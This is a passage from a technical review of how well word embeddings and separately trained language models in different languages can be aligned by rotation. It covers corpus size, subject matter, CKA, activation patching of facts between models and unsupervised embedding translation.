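Reducing the vectors from 300 dimensions to 40 raised the search's score from nearly zero to 15.3% for Finnish, 13.5% for Estonian and 24.2% for Greek, while the score for Spanish fell to 50.3%. Søgaard and colleagues suspect that the larger embeddings had overfitted to rare peculiarities of these languages. Korchinski and colleagues' model suggests a similar explanation, since the weakest directions of a co-occurrence table contain mostly noise, and a table built from a small corpus has more noise.

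In the 2018 experiments, the text also had a large effect when the languages stayed the same. Søgaard and colleagues cut three kinds of corpus (Wikipedia, European Parliament proceedings and medical documents) to 1.1 million sentences per language. The search aligned English with Spanish well when both sides came from the same kind of text, but scored close to zero when they didn't. Even with Wikipedia on both sides, the smaller samples lowered the score from about 81% to 46.5%.

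Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, measured the Gromov–Hausdorff distance between embeddings of the 5,000 most frequent words in each language for ten language pairs. English was 0.17 from French and 0.20 from Spanish, but 0.44 from Russian, 0.50 from Hindi and 0.92 from Korean. Larger distances correlated with worse translation retrieval, at 0.87 for the adversarial method and about 0.75 for methods that use a dictionary. They concluded that the more distantly related two languages are, the more their embedding spaces differ in shape.

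Some of their own distances don't fit this conclusion. Spanish was further from French (0.24) than English was, though Spanish and French both descend from Latin. Swedish and English are both Germanic, yet Swedish was 0.46 from English, further than Russian or Ukrainian (0.34). The vectors came from Wikipedia, and Vulić and colleagues point out that a bot wrote most of the articles in the Swedish edition. Formulaic text could easily distort an embedding's shape in ways unrelated to the Swedish language.

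### Training on translated text

Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, removed differences in subject matter by training on ParaCrawl, a web corpus in which every sentence has a translation. They compared two procedures on the same text. The first trained a skip-gram embedding for each language separately and aligned the two with Artetxe and colleagues' self-learning method. The second trained both languages together with a version of skip-gram that predicts the neighbours of a word and of its translation. The table gives precision at 1 for translation into English and the eigenvector similarity. The similarity values aren't comparable with those in the previous table because they were calculated on 10,000 words.

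| Language | English tokens (millions) | Precision, trained separately | Precision, trained together | Eigenvector similarity, separately | Eigenvector similarity, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 503 | 65.3 | 70.6 | 39.4 | 32.8 |
| Spanish | 492 | 65.4 | 68.7 | 47.8 | 31.2 |
| Italian | 308 | 64.1 | 71.5 | 43.9 | 26.5 |
| Finnish | 55 | 26.3 | 65.2 | 115.9 | 28.9 |

Ormazabal and colleagues conclude that the poor fit comes from training the spaces separately, since joint training produces a good fit even for Finnish. This result is useful for building translation systems, but it is weaker as evidence about the languages, because joint training gives a Finnish word and its English translation the same contexts to predict, which forces the two spaces into similar shapes.

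The separately trained embeddings are more informative because each pair covers the same content, so differences in subject matter can't explain why Finnish did so much worse than the other three languages. Ormazabal and colleagues attribute the gap partly to Finnish grammar and partly to the smaller corpus. They didn't shrink the other corpora to Finnish's 55 million tokens, which would have separated the two effects.

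### Changing the text while keeping the language

In 2020, two years after their first study, Vulić and the same two colleagues attributed much more of the poor fit to the text than they had before. They aligned English with many other languages and found that retrieval performance correlated at 0.72 with the size of the other language's Wikipedia. Many of the largest Wikipedias are in languages related to English, so this correlation alone doesn't settle the cause. The researchers therefore took languages with large Wikipedias and made their training conditions worse, one condition at a time.

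To isolate the effect of the amount of text, they drew samples of 10,000 to 15 million sentences from the Spanish, Arabic and Japanese Wikipedias. They trained an embedding on each sample and aligned it with an English embedding trained on the full Wikipedia. Retrieval and the similarity scores improved with more text in all three languages, even though Japanese is agglutinative and Arabic changes the vowels inside its words. In Spanish, results for frequent words stopped improving at one or two million sentences, and rarer words needed about ten million. Ten million sentences is about the size of the Catalan or Ukrainian Wikipedia, and most Wikipedias are much smaller.

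A poor fit could also come from too little training. Researchers usually make the same number of passes over every corpus, so an embedding from a small corpus gets fewer updates as well as less varied text. To test the effect of updates alone, Vulić and colleagues kept the full corpus and saved copies of the embedding during training. Alignment with English kept improving for as long as they trained. The similarity scores kept rising after retrieval had levelled off, so two studies of the same languages and corpora could report different similarities because one trained for longer.

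They also aligned English with itself. If only differences between languages matter, an English embedding from a small sample should match one from the full Wikipedia perfectly. The sample had to reach a million sentences before every frequent word matched itself, and five million before the rarer words did. Below those sizes, English fits English imperfectly for reasons that would affect any other language too.

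The remaining controls compare Spanish with Basque, Galician and Quechua, three languages from regions where people also speak Spanish. Vulić and colleagues first cut the Spanish Wikipedia to the size of the other corpus. Next they matched the topics by using only articles that exist in both languages and taking a similar number of words from each. Finally they lemmatised the text, replacing every word with its dictionary form, so that *hablamos* (we speak) becomes *hablar*. They repeated the procedure with Bengali and Tamil. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks for alignment with English. A gap is the first language's score minus the second's.

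| Training text | Spanish | Basque | Spanish–Basque gap | Spanish–Quechua gap | Spanish–Galician gap | Bengali–Tamil gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 | 0.506 | 0.068 | 0.101 |
| Random samples, equal size | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 | −0.017 | 0.017 | 0.069 |
| Matched articles | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 | 0.021 | −0.002 | 0.065 |
| Matched articles, lemmatised | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.031 |

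With equal amounts of text, Spanish was as hard to align with English as Quechua was, so Quechua's poor score doesn't need a linguistic explanation. But the samples had only 409,000 tokens and all the scores were below 0.1, so neither embedding captured much. The result therefore doesn't show how well Quechua would align if it had as much text as Spanish usually has.

Basque is the more interesting case because both languages had enough text (14.3 million tokens) to align reasonably well. Equalising the size narrowed the gap by only 0.040, and matching the topics by another 0.008. Lemmatising narrowed it by 0.114, but almost entirely by lowering the Spanish score, and the Basque score fell slightly too. If inflection made Basque hard to align, removing it should have raised the Basque score.

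Lemmatising may have helped Basque about as much as it hurt. Vulić and colleagues aligned embeddings of the lemmatised text with an ordinary English embedding, in which *speak* and *spoke* are still separate words, and this mismatch probably lowers accuracy for every language. Aligning lemmatised Basque with lemmatised English would have been a cleaner test. After all the controls, a gap of 0.129 remained, about a quarter of the Spanish score, and Vulić and colleagues think the remaining grammatical differences may explain it.

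Ample text doesn't remove the mismatch between related languages either. Even with the full English and Spanish Wikipedias, the relational similarity between the two languages was only 0.65 for common words and 0.56 for rarer ones.

### Training an embedding to resemble English

If the training conditions cause much of the mismatch, changing the training might repair it. Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *IsoVec*, trained embeddings for Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil by minimising a combined loss, the number that training tries to make small:

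loss = (1 − *β*) · (skip-gram loss) + *β* · (dissimilarity to English)

The English embedding stays fixed, and *β* sets how strongly it pulls on the other language's embedding. Some of the dissimilarity measures they tried use 6,000 to 7,000 known translations, and others use none. One measure that uses no translations computes the cosines between all pairs of the 2,000 most frequent words in each language, sorts the two lists, and rewards a high correlation between them. Because the lists are sorted, this measure only encourages the two spaces to have the same distribution of similarities.

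Their test used mismatched data, with Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil embeddings trained on 8 to 15 million tokens of news and English embeddings trained on 750 million tokens of web pages with a slightly different program. Aligning ordinary embeddings without a dictionary found no correct translations in any of the three languages. Adding the sorted-cosine term raised precision to 13.5% for Bengali, 13.1% for Ukrainian and 6.8% for Tamil, about the same as or better than ordinary embeddings trained on matching news text. *GRI* (2023) uses a different similarity term, built on a graph that connects related words, and gets stable results on the same mismatched data.

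This alignment is weaker evidence of a shared shape than one between independently trained embeddings, because the training objective rewards the Bengali space for resembling the English one. Its success partly reflects how well training met that objective. The improvement on test words that the objective never paired is still informative, since bringing the common words closer to their English counterparts evidently improved the positions of other words too.

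It also fits the earlier point that skip-gram's objective has many equally good solutions that aren't rotations of one another. The extra term may select a solution that resembles English from several that suit the Bengali text equally well, in which case part of the original mismatch was arbitrary. Or it may distort the Bengali embedding to make it resemble the English one. Comparing how well embeddings trained with and without the term predict Bengali text or match Bengali speakers' similarity judgements would distinguish these possibilities. Marchisio and colleagues leave evaluation within each language to future work.

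They also found that the usual similarity scores predict translation retrieval poorly within one language pair. Across 25 training runs for Ukrainian, the correlation between relational similarity and precision was −0.54, when it should have been positive. It was also −0.54 for Tamil. Patra and colleagues' strong correlations compared different languages, which also differ in the size and quality of their corpora. Those differences could affect both the distances and the translations without one causing the other.

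### Words whose meanings differ

An average score for a language pair can hide differences between words. Vulić and colleagues cite the Spanish *dedo*, which means both "finger" and "toe". No amount of extra text will give it a perfect English match, though they consider such cases relatively rare.

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, measured how closely individual words agree across languages. They compared 1,010 concepts in 41 languages, using fastText vectors trained on the Wikipedias. To compare English *beautiful* with French *beau*, for example, they took the nearest neighbours of *beautiful*, such as *colourful* and *love*, and correlated their similarities to *beautiful* with their French translations' similarities to *beau*. They then repeated the calculation from French to English and averaged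 the two correlations. This method needs a list of translations but doesn't require rotating one language's vectors onto another's.

The scores were checked against human ratings of how well 201 Dutch and English words translate each other. The correlation was 0.33 for single words and 0.60 for averages over subject areas, so the measure is noisy for any particular word.

Numbers, words for time and close family terms agreed best, with scores between 0.49 and 0.84. *Dog* scored 0.37, *water* 0.28, and *feather* and *branch* only 0.12. These low scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that words for natural things agree because everyone lives in the same world. Thompson and colleagues suggest that numbers and family terms do well because a few dimensions, such as generation and gender, organise them.

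Thompson and colleagues provide a baseline for the scores by comparing English with English, using embeddings from two different corpora. The average agreement was 0.53, so a good part of the shortfall from 1 does not come from differences between languages.

Word embeddings aligned more closely between languages whose speakers have similar cultures. Thompson and colleagues measured culture by 92 non-linguistic traits, and the effect remained after they controlled for geography and shared linguistic history. They also repeated their analyses with film and television subtitles and with a mixture of Wikipedia and web text, so the results don't depend entirely on encyclopedias. But similar societies probably also write about similar things, in which case a cultural difference between two languages is partly a difference between their corpora.

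One of their results points to the language more directly. Danish builds some number words on twenties, so that *tres* (60) comes from three times twenty. These irregular number words matched other languages less well than the regular Danish ones did. Danes presumably use 60 for much the same purposes as everyone else, so the subject matter can't easily explain this. The spelling might, because fastText builds a word's vector partly from its sequences of letters, and an irregular spelling could move the vector even if Danes use the word exactly as others use theirs.

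### Clusters, concreteness and climate

Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) compared 35 languages in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*. They divided words into ten groups by concreteness and found that the more concrete groups agreed better across languages, a relationship Thompson and colleagues had not found. Lewis and colleagues attributed the difference to sampling. They used 10,000 words drawn from the whole vocabulary and compared all the distances between them, while Thompson and colleagues used a selected list and only each word's nearest neighbours.

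Their main finding is that distances between words in the same cluster, such as foods or body parts, agree better across languages than distances between words in different clusters. For example, two languages may both have a cluster of religious words and a cluster of music words, but these clusters may be close together in one language and far apart in the other. Part of the contrast could be statistical, because similarities between words in different clusters are mostly low and vary little, so noise has more influence on how well two sets of them correlate. The same contrast might therefore appear between two English corpora.

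Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026) also found that agreement between languages depends on the comparison words. Their paper, *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, describes about a thousand concepts in 53 languages by their distances to other words. Average agreement was 0.33 when those words were a concept's 100 nearest neighbours and 0.42 when they were the whole word list. It rose to 0.63 with words for 13 dimensions that brain research has identified, such as colour, taste, number and emotion. Only about one in 200 sets of 13 random dimensions did as well, so averaging over groups of words doesn't explain the gain.

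Differences in climate between the places where people speak these languages explained some of the variation that geography, culture and language history did not. Fu and colleagues then had 253 speakers of eight languages rate words on the 13 dimensions and found the climate effect in the ratings too. Because the ratings don't depend on a training corpus, they are better evidence than another set of embeddings that meanings really differ. However, climate is part of the speakers' surroundings, so this is a difference in what people experience, not in grammar or vocabulary.

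### Words with no equivalent

When one language lacks a word that another has, a poor match is the correct result. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether vectors can reveal such lexical gaps among Korean and English emotion adjectives. They used hidden states, the vectors a language model computes for each token at each layer, from models trained on both languages. They put each adjective into the sentence "I am X" or its Korean counterpart and used the CSLS score to find its nearest neighbour in the other language. In a hand-made list, 19 Korean and 27 English words had no single-word translation.

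Jung and colleagues compared 4,000 versions of the embeddings in each direction, varying the model, the layer and the processing. Gap words had weaker nearest neighbours than ordinary words in 94% of the versions for Korean and 97% for English. A classifier that combined the scores caught 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones, but it also raised a fair number of false alarms. The Korean word it missed has two senses, and only one of them lacks an English word.

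The signal for a gap word is its similarity to its nearest neighbour, not the residual that a rotation leaves. Rotating one language onto the other generally made gap words harder to detect. This is unsurprising, because the models had already learned both languages in one space. Jung and colleagues also fitted each rotation on fewer than 200 word pairs in at least 256 dimensions, which leaves much of the rotation undetermined.

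People identified the gaps independently of any corpus, so this is good evidence that a difference in vocabulary can cause a poor fit for individual words. But gap words may be rarer than words with ready translations, and rare words tend to fit worse anyway. The test covers one language pair and one subject, and emotion words were among those that earlier studies found to vary most.

### Separating a language from its subject matter

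In most of these comparisons, the speakers of the two languages also write about different things. Two designs come closest to separating language from subject matter, but each still has a confound.

Lewis and colleagues analysed 38,500 English essays from the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. Native speakers of 35 languages wrote them, 1,100 per language, in response to the same 28 prompts. Although the essays shared a language and broad topics, those by people with the same native language were closer to one another than to the other essays. This was true for all 35 languages, but the effect was smaller in essays with high marks. Embeddings trained on these essays showed the same patterns for clusters and concreteness as the Wikipedia embeddings.

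Lewis and colleagues infer that people carry associations from their native language into English. The essays also fit a simpler explanation, that students from different countries write about different things. A Greek and a Japanese student writing about food will describe different meals, whatever language they think in. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that the source of the differences is an open question. Their main candidates are experience of the world and accidents of vocabulary, such as one word having two unrelated meanings.

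Ormazabal and colleagues trained separate embeddings on sentences that are translations of each other, which controls for content much more tightly. The embeddings can still differ because of the language, the size of the corpus, chance and any traces of the original wording in the translations. Vulić and colleagues' Spanish samples give a rough idea of the effect of size. At about 54 million tokens, close to the size of the Finnish corpus, results had stopped improving for frequent Spanish words but not for rarer ones. Ormazabal and colleagues' test dictionary draws equally on five frequency bands, so the small corpus must account for some of Finnish's shortfall of nearly 40 points. I would guess it doesn't account for all of the shortfall, but no experiment here measures its share.

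A cleaner design would change the language and keep the content the same. Vulić and colleagues mention work by Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen, who generated artificial versions of English that each change one grammatical feature. The method needs grammatically annotated sentences, and Vulić and colleagues judged it infeasible to reproduce every feature that separates Spanish from Basque this way. To test a single feature, it would be enough to train one embedding on the altered text and one on the original, then compare their mismatch with the mismatch between two runs on the original. Vocabulary would be easier still to test, since replacing every *finger* and *toe* in an English corpus with one invented word would mimic the Spanish *dedo*, which covers both, without changing anything else the corpus describes.

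## Rotating separately trained language models onto each other

A word table holds one vector per word. A language model such as BERT also starts from a table of vectors, but it adds many layers of computation, which could blur or sharpen the structure that two languages share. Since 2019, researchers have tested this by taking models trained on one language each, with no shared text or parameters, and looking for a rotation that maps one model's vectors onto the other's.

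### From one vector per word to many

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer combines information from other tokens in the text and adds the result to that token's vector. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. A word's hidden states therefore change with its context. BERT models learn to fill in blanked-out words and use the text on both sides of a token. Causal models, such as the GPT series, learn to predict the next token and use only the text before it.

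Each layer has its own space, so each needs its own rotation. A dictionary can't directly supply the matched pairs, because a word no longer has a single vector, so researchers usually match a sentence with its translation. The two rarely have the same number of tokens, so researchers pool the hidden states into one vector per sentence. The simplest way is to average them all. For causal models, a weighted average that favours later tokens tends to work better, because only those tokens' hidden states can reflect most of the sentence. In a sentence of five tokens, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. Researchers can instead work out which words translate each other and average only the pieces of each word, which gives one vector per word in context.

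Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, argues that independently trained networks can be compared only through matched examples. But the kind of match limits what a good fit can show. A sentence vector mixes subject, style and length, and a translation shares most of these with the original. A good fit between sentence vectors therefore shows that the two models arrange passages similarly, but not that singular and plural differ by the same direction in both.

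### One-language BERT models

In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) compared separate BERT models for English, French, German, Russian and Chinese. Each model had eight layers and 768-dimensional hidden states, and was trained on Wikipedia in its own language.

Wu and colleagues fitted rotations at several levels. The token embeddings, the table at the bottom of each model, translated words slightly better than fastText vectors for a vocabulary of the same size. For the layers above, they ran 500,000 sentences through each model and averaged each word's hidden states over all its occurrences. These averages also aligned, better in higher layers than in lower ones, but not as well as fastText vectors. Whole sentences aligned best in the lower layers. With a rotation fitted on only 10,000 translated sentences, they could often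 find a new sentence's translation, but accuracy stayed below the 95% reached by systems trained on millions of translations.

In their most interesting test, Wu and colleagues trained a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure, on the English model's hidden states. They then ran Chinese sentences through the Chinese model, rotated the hidden states into the English space and gave them to the parser. They did the same with a program that finds names. Both programs worked reasonably well, and best with the middle layers. A single model trained on both languages generally did better, but its lead was larger for names than for parsing, and they suggest that information about grammar may be easier to align with a simple map. This is useful evidence because translation retrieval hardly tests grammar.

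They also computed CKA between the models at every layer. The scores were well above those for networks with random weights, and higher between models of closely related languages. But all five corpora were Wikipedias, so they covered much of the same subject matter.

### Nine languages and thirty-six pairs

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with causal models. Most of its models come from Goldfish, a family with a separate model for each of 350 languages. The study covers English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. Each model has 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers and 125 million parameters, and was trained on 1,000 MB of text, adjusted for how much information a megabyte carries in each language.

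They ran translated sentences from four collections through the models and calculated CKA for all 36 pairs of languages, each with a shuffled control. On FLORES-200, one of the four collections, the final layers gave these averages:

| Pooling | Matched sentences | Shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Average weighted towards later tokens | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Plain average | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| One vector per aligned word | 0.38 | 0.03 |

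The summary figures differ slightly from the paper's pair-by-pair results, which work out to 0.79 and 0.23 for the plain average. The gap between matched and shuffled is almost the same either way.

Zhou and colleagues take the gap as a measure of shared meaning. That is mostly fair, but shuffling also breaks up matches in length, digits and names, which a sentence and its translation share regardless of what a model has learned about meaning. Vectors for single aligned words are less affected by this, and their gap is smaller but still large, at 0.35.

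The fit varies by language pair. English scored 0.81 with French and 0.82 with German, while Chinese scored 0.64 with Arabic and 0.65 with Hindi. Zhou and colleagues compared the scores with several measures of distance between languages from a database of linguistic features. Differences in syntax predicted the fit best, with a rank correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.44 for geographic distance and −0.37 for distance in the family tree. The fit also tended to be worse when the models predicted text in their own languages poorly (−0.43), but syntactic distance still improved the prediction after accounting for this. Each of the nine languages appears in eight of the 36 pairs, so the evidence is weaker than 36 independent measurements would give.

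Matched CKA also rose with more training text, at every step from 5 MB to 10, 100 and 1,000 MB, while the shuffled score stayed low. The models have 39 million parameters at the two smallest sizes and 125 million at the two largest, so the step from 10 to 100 MB changes the model size as well as the amount of text. An English model trained on 1,000 MB was closer to an English model trained on 100 MB than to any other language's model of that size.

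Some of this agreement might come from the architecture and training recipe that all Goldfish models share. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared the English Goldfish model with Pythia-160M, an English model from another group. The fit was above the shuffled control at every layer but dipped in the middle layers, whereas the fit between Goldfish models stayed flat across layers. The dip suggests that the shared design does contribute to the agreement, at least in the middle layers.

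They then compared five models of roughly a billion parameters from different research groups, one each for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. The ten pairs averaged 0.71, against 0.18 when shuffled. It is less clear that all five models are monolingual. The Polish model has the architecture of Qwen2.5, a multilingual family, and if its developers also started from Qwen's weights, its earlier training included other languages. About half of the training text for Minerva, the Italian model, is English, according to its developers. The three pairs that include neither model still score 0.70 for English and Chinese, 0.84 for English and Portuguese, and 0.69 for Chinese and Portuguese.

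### Finding the translation with one rotation

CKA indicates that some good alignment exists but does not produce it. Zhou and colleagues then fitted three kinds of map between the Goldfish models, using about 4,000 translated sentences per language pair, and tested them on about 1,000 others. The table gives the percentage of test sentences whose translation was the nearest vector after mapping, first among the test sentences alone and then with the training sentences added as wrong answers.

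| Map, final layer | Test sentences only | Training sentences added | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7 | 77.5 | 0.689 |
| Any linear map plus a shift | 81.4 | 66.3 | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9 | 64.3 | 0.456 |

The freer maps have lower errors on unseen sentences than rotations do, but they find fewer translations. Smith and colleagues had found the same advantage for rotations with word vectors. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to stretching, which they say lowers the error but changes the angles that retrieval depends on.

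Retrieval is easier in the middle layers than at the end. With the harder pool, the rotation from English found 98.1% of French sentences at layer 8, 98.7% of Russian sentences at layer 6, and 97.7% of Chinese and 92.2% of Arabic sentences at layer 8.

Despite these high scores, the rotated vectors were still far from their targets. For those four languages at layer 8, the residual was between 0.79 and 0.93 times the size of the target vectors. If rotated and target vectors are about equally long, the typical cosine between a sentence and its translation is only 0.57 to 0.69. Artetxe and colleagues measured a similar cosine, 0.582, between English and Italian word vectors, and retrieval also worked there.

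The residual mismatch is also spread over many directions. The French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic hidden states vary mostly along 43 to 67 directions out of 768, while the residual takes up 147 to 246. Around 90% of the residual lies outside the ten directions in which the target varies most. Zhou and colleagues suggest that errors in these minor directions may have little effect on what the model does. That may be true for finding a translation, but a relation such as past tense could lie in those directions.

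### Moving a fact from one model to another

Two models' vectors can match geometrically even if one model can't use the other's. Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model could use another's vectors through activation patching, which involves replacing a hidden state inside a running model and observing how the output changes. One example prompt is the German "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist" (the capital of France is).

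1. Run the English model on "The capital of Japan is" and save the hidden state at the last token of *Japan* in every layer.
2. Apply each layer's rotation to the saved state. These are the rotations fitted on translated sentences, with no adjustment for the new task.
3. Run the German model on its own prompt about France. From a chosen starting layer to the last, replace the hidden state at the last token of *Frankreich* with the rotated English one.
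4. Check whether the German model now gives *Tokio* a higher log-probability as the next word than it did without the replacement.

The replaced state is the one at the country's name, so the German model has to carry the information to the end of the prompt by its own computation. Replacing only the state at the last token in a single layer had barely any effect, even when the new state came from the same model.

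Thirty countries give 870 ordered pairs of inserted and original country. The rotated English state raised the probability of the inserted country's capital in 66% to 85% of pairs, depending on whether the receiving model was French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese. Inserting the receiving model's own hidden state from a prompt about the other country raised it in 76% to 98% of pairs. Random vectors with the same average and spread as the English states did so in nearly 50%, and English states inserted without the rotation did so in fewer than 50%, so the effect depends on the rotation.

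Zhou and colleagues count a pair as a success whenever *Tokio* becomes more likely, even if *Paris* remains the top answer. This is a looser standard than flipping the German model's prediction, which is how they describe it. They left the unrestricted linear map out of their main results because it raised the probability of both capitals, often raising the original one more. The main scores for the rotation don't compare the two increases. Zhou and colleagues also chose the starting layer for each language that gave the highest scores. For German, fixing it at layer 2 lowers the rotation's success rate from 85% to 79.7%.

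They kept that starting point and tested six more relations between English and German with the same rotations. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Relation | Pairs | German model's own state | Rotated English state | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 870 | 97.6 | 79.7 | 48.5 |
| City to country | 870 | 96.2 | 74.7 | 43.3 |
| Country to continent | 398 | 87.9 | 53.3 | 5.3 |
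| Landmark to city | 450 | 76.7 | 60.7 | 38.9 |
| Work to author | 132 | 54.5 | 47.0 | 17.4 |
| Work to composer | 56 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 64.3 |
| Invention to inventor | 56 | 55.4 | 69.6 | 39.3 |

The rotated state beats the random vector in every row, which is good evidence that the rotation carries specific facts. The random vector's rate ranges from 5.3% to 64.3%, so each rate should be compared with the random vector's rate in the same row, not with 50%. The 56 pairs in each of the last two rows combine only eight facts, which is too few to say much about either relation. In those rows the English state even scores higher than the German model's own state, perhaps because the English model has learned those facts better.

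All seven relations are facts about named things, which any large corpus in any of these languages is likely to mention. The test therefore measures shared knowledge of the world more than shared grammar. Zhou and colleagues scored only the first piece of each answer, not longer output. Their models have at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they ran the patching only on the 125-million-parameter ones.

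### Alignments without pairs, and within one family

Zhou and colleagues needed translated sentences to fit their rotation. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mapped between text embedding models without any matched passages. These models turn a whole passage into one vector for search. Their program, vec2vec, is trained on a million vectors from each of two models, with no passages shared between the two sets. It maps one model's vectors to the other's with a neural network, which can bend the space as well as rotate it. Like Conneau and colleagues' search for word translations, vec2vec uses adversarial training. It is also trained to return each vector to its starting point after a round trip between the two spaces, and to keep the dot products between passages close to those in the target space.

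Jha and colleagues then measured how often the translated vector of a new passage was closest to the right one among 8,192. Three of their models, GTE, Stella and E5, were built from the same kind of BERT network, and between these the right vector was nearest at least 99% of the time even without translation. Models of different origin are therefore the better test. Between those, the right vector was nearest 0% of the time without translation and 82% to 100% of the time with vec2vec. The vec2vec scores come from the best of several training runs, because the adversarial method is unstable.

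Jha and colleagues see this as support for a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that large models converge on one representation of the world. But both sets of training passages came from one collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. On medical records, the same maps between models of different origin led to the right vector only 1% to 60% of the time. So the learned maps depend a good deal on the kind of text, as Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić had found with word translations.

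Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, instead studied the token embeddings of models within one family, such as the four sizes of GPT-2. The sizes use vectors of different dimensions, so the researchers compared each model's table of cosines between 20,000 tokens, which needs no rotation. In GPT-2 and Llama 3, these tables usually correlated strongly, and the small neighbourhoods around each token were also similar. A linear map between two sizes could transfer directions that steer a model's behaviour. The correlations were low in the Gemma 2 family.

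Llama 3 is a more informative exception. Its larger models use one table to read tokens and another to score candidates for the next token. The output tables matched those of the other model sizes, but the input tables did not. Both tables in a model are trained on the same text, so neither the language nor the corpus can explain why only one of them matches. Lee and colleagues assume that the models in a family share much of their training data, but do not know how much.

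### Separate corpora with common sources

The models in Zhou and colleagues' main comparison were trained on separate corpora, but the corpora are of the same kind. According to *Goldfish* (2024), they combine web crawls such as OSCAR with Wikipedia and data from No Language Left Behind, a translation project. The French and German corpora may therefore describe many of the same people and events, and might even contain some translations of the same sentences. Zhou and colleagues checked 5,000 lines from the corpus of each of the eight other main languages for stray English and found it in at most 0.1% of the lines, too little to explain the fit, but this check can't detect shared subject matter.

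These models are much better evidence about the effect of corpus size than the word embeddings of the previous decade. Vulić and colleagues had traced much of the poor fit between distant languages to their small Wikipedias. The nine Goldfish corpora are equal in size, yet Chinese and Hindi still fit each other less well than English and French, so the amount of text can't explain the difference. The cause might be the languages themselves, as the correlation with syntax suggests, or the texts might differ more in content when the speakers live further apart. The different kinds of distance are correlated with one another, and Zhou and colleagues do not try to separate them.

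Wu and colleagues have some evidence on the effect of content, from models trained on two languages at once. When they replaced the non-English Wikipedia with an equal amount of web text, scores for transfer from English to the other language fell by an average of 2.5 points for parsing and 6.2 for name-finding. Names were also affected more than grammar in Kementchedjhieva and colleagues' word vectors. Much of the structure remained after the change of text, but joint training may itself have helped to keep the two languages aligned.

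Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, ran *The Little Prince* through English, French and Chinese BERT models, fitted a rotation on half of the story's 1,649 aligned sentences and tested it on the other half. The correlation between rotated and actual coordinates was on average 0.115 higher than for untrained models, and peaked at 0.154 in the later middle layers. The effect is modest, though the score isn't comparable with CKA, and 825 sentences are few for fitting a rotation in 768 dimensions.

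Zada and colleagues also had brain scans of native speakers listening to the story in English, French or Chinese. They learned to predict an English listener's brain activity from the English model's hidden states, and the same predictions fitted French and Chinese listeners hearing the same sentences in their own languages. The fit was slightly weaker than within a language, mostly in regions that process speech sounds. This is good evidence that listeners respond to the story's content in similar ways, but less direct evidence about the models, since predicting a French listener's brain activity from the English model doesn't involve the French model. The researchers also warn that a professional translation may make languages look more alike than they are, and that differences in the topics people write about online could be mistaken for differences between languages.

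In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) ran a controlled experiment that varied the training languages and measured the effect on English alone. They trained 40 models of the same design, some on English only and some on English plus one of eight other languages. They rotated each bilingual model onto an English-only one using 3,000 common English words, then tested 1,000 other English concepts. For each concept, they measured its position along 50 fixed contrasts, such as where *wedding dress* falls between *white* and *red*. In all 32 comparisons, the difference between a bilingual model and an English-only one was larger than the difference between two English-only models trained with different random seeds.

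The extra difference averaged 0.386 in the hidden states but only 0.014 in the token embeddings. The second language shifted concepts along particular contrasts, but the lists of each concept's nearest neighbours changed only slightly more than they did between seeds. Each bilingual model also had only one random seed, and Mukherjee and colleagues do not identify the cause of the shift. A French corpus adds French subject matter as well as French grammar, so either could be responsible.

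In their results, the median extra difference was 0.16 when both models were trained on the same amount of English from the same documents, and 0.18 when the documents differed. When the English-only model was trained on twice as much English, the figures rose to 0.53 and 0.32. Doubling the English text thus appears to have moved English concepts at least about as far as adding a second language did.

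## What an alignment can and cannot show about a model's representations

Zhou and colleagues found that a rotation fitted on translated sentences can carry a fact from an English model into a German one. Concluding from this that both models have learned the same picture of the world means making four claims, each of which has its own rival explanation.

| Claim | What else could produce a good fit | Evidence against the rival explanation |
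|---|---|---|
| The two spaces share relative geometry | Wide vectors, few examples, a search over many layers | Shuffled pairs score much lower in the same procedure |
| The geometry has a common cause in training | One architecture applied to the same inputs | Untrained models of the same design score much lower |
| That cause is the language or the world | Training texts with the same documents or subjects | The fit survives between texts that differ in content |
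| The models use the geometry | Information that is present but idle | Changing one model's states alters its output as predicted |

### Agreement beyond chance

The CKA between unrelated sets of vectors rises with the number of dimensions. If 1,024 sentences are given random vectors from two independent generators, the CKA is about 0.20 in 256 dimensions and about 0.80 in 4,096, so wider models look more alike even if their representations are unrelated. Nearest-neighbour overlap is much safer, because two unrelated lists of ten neighbours among 1,024 sentences overlap by about 1% at any width.

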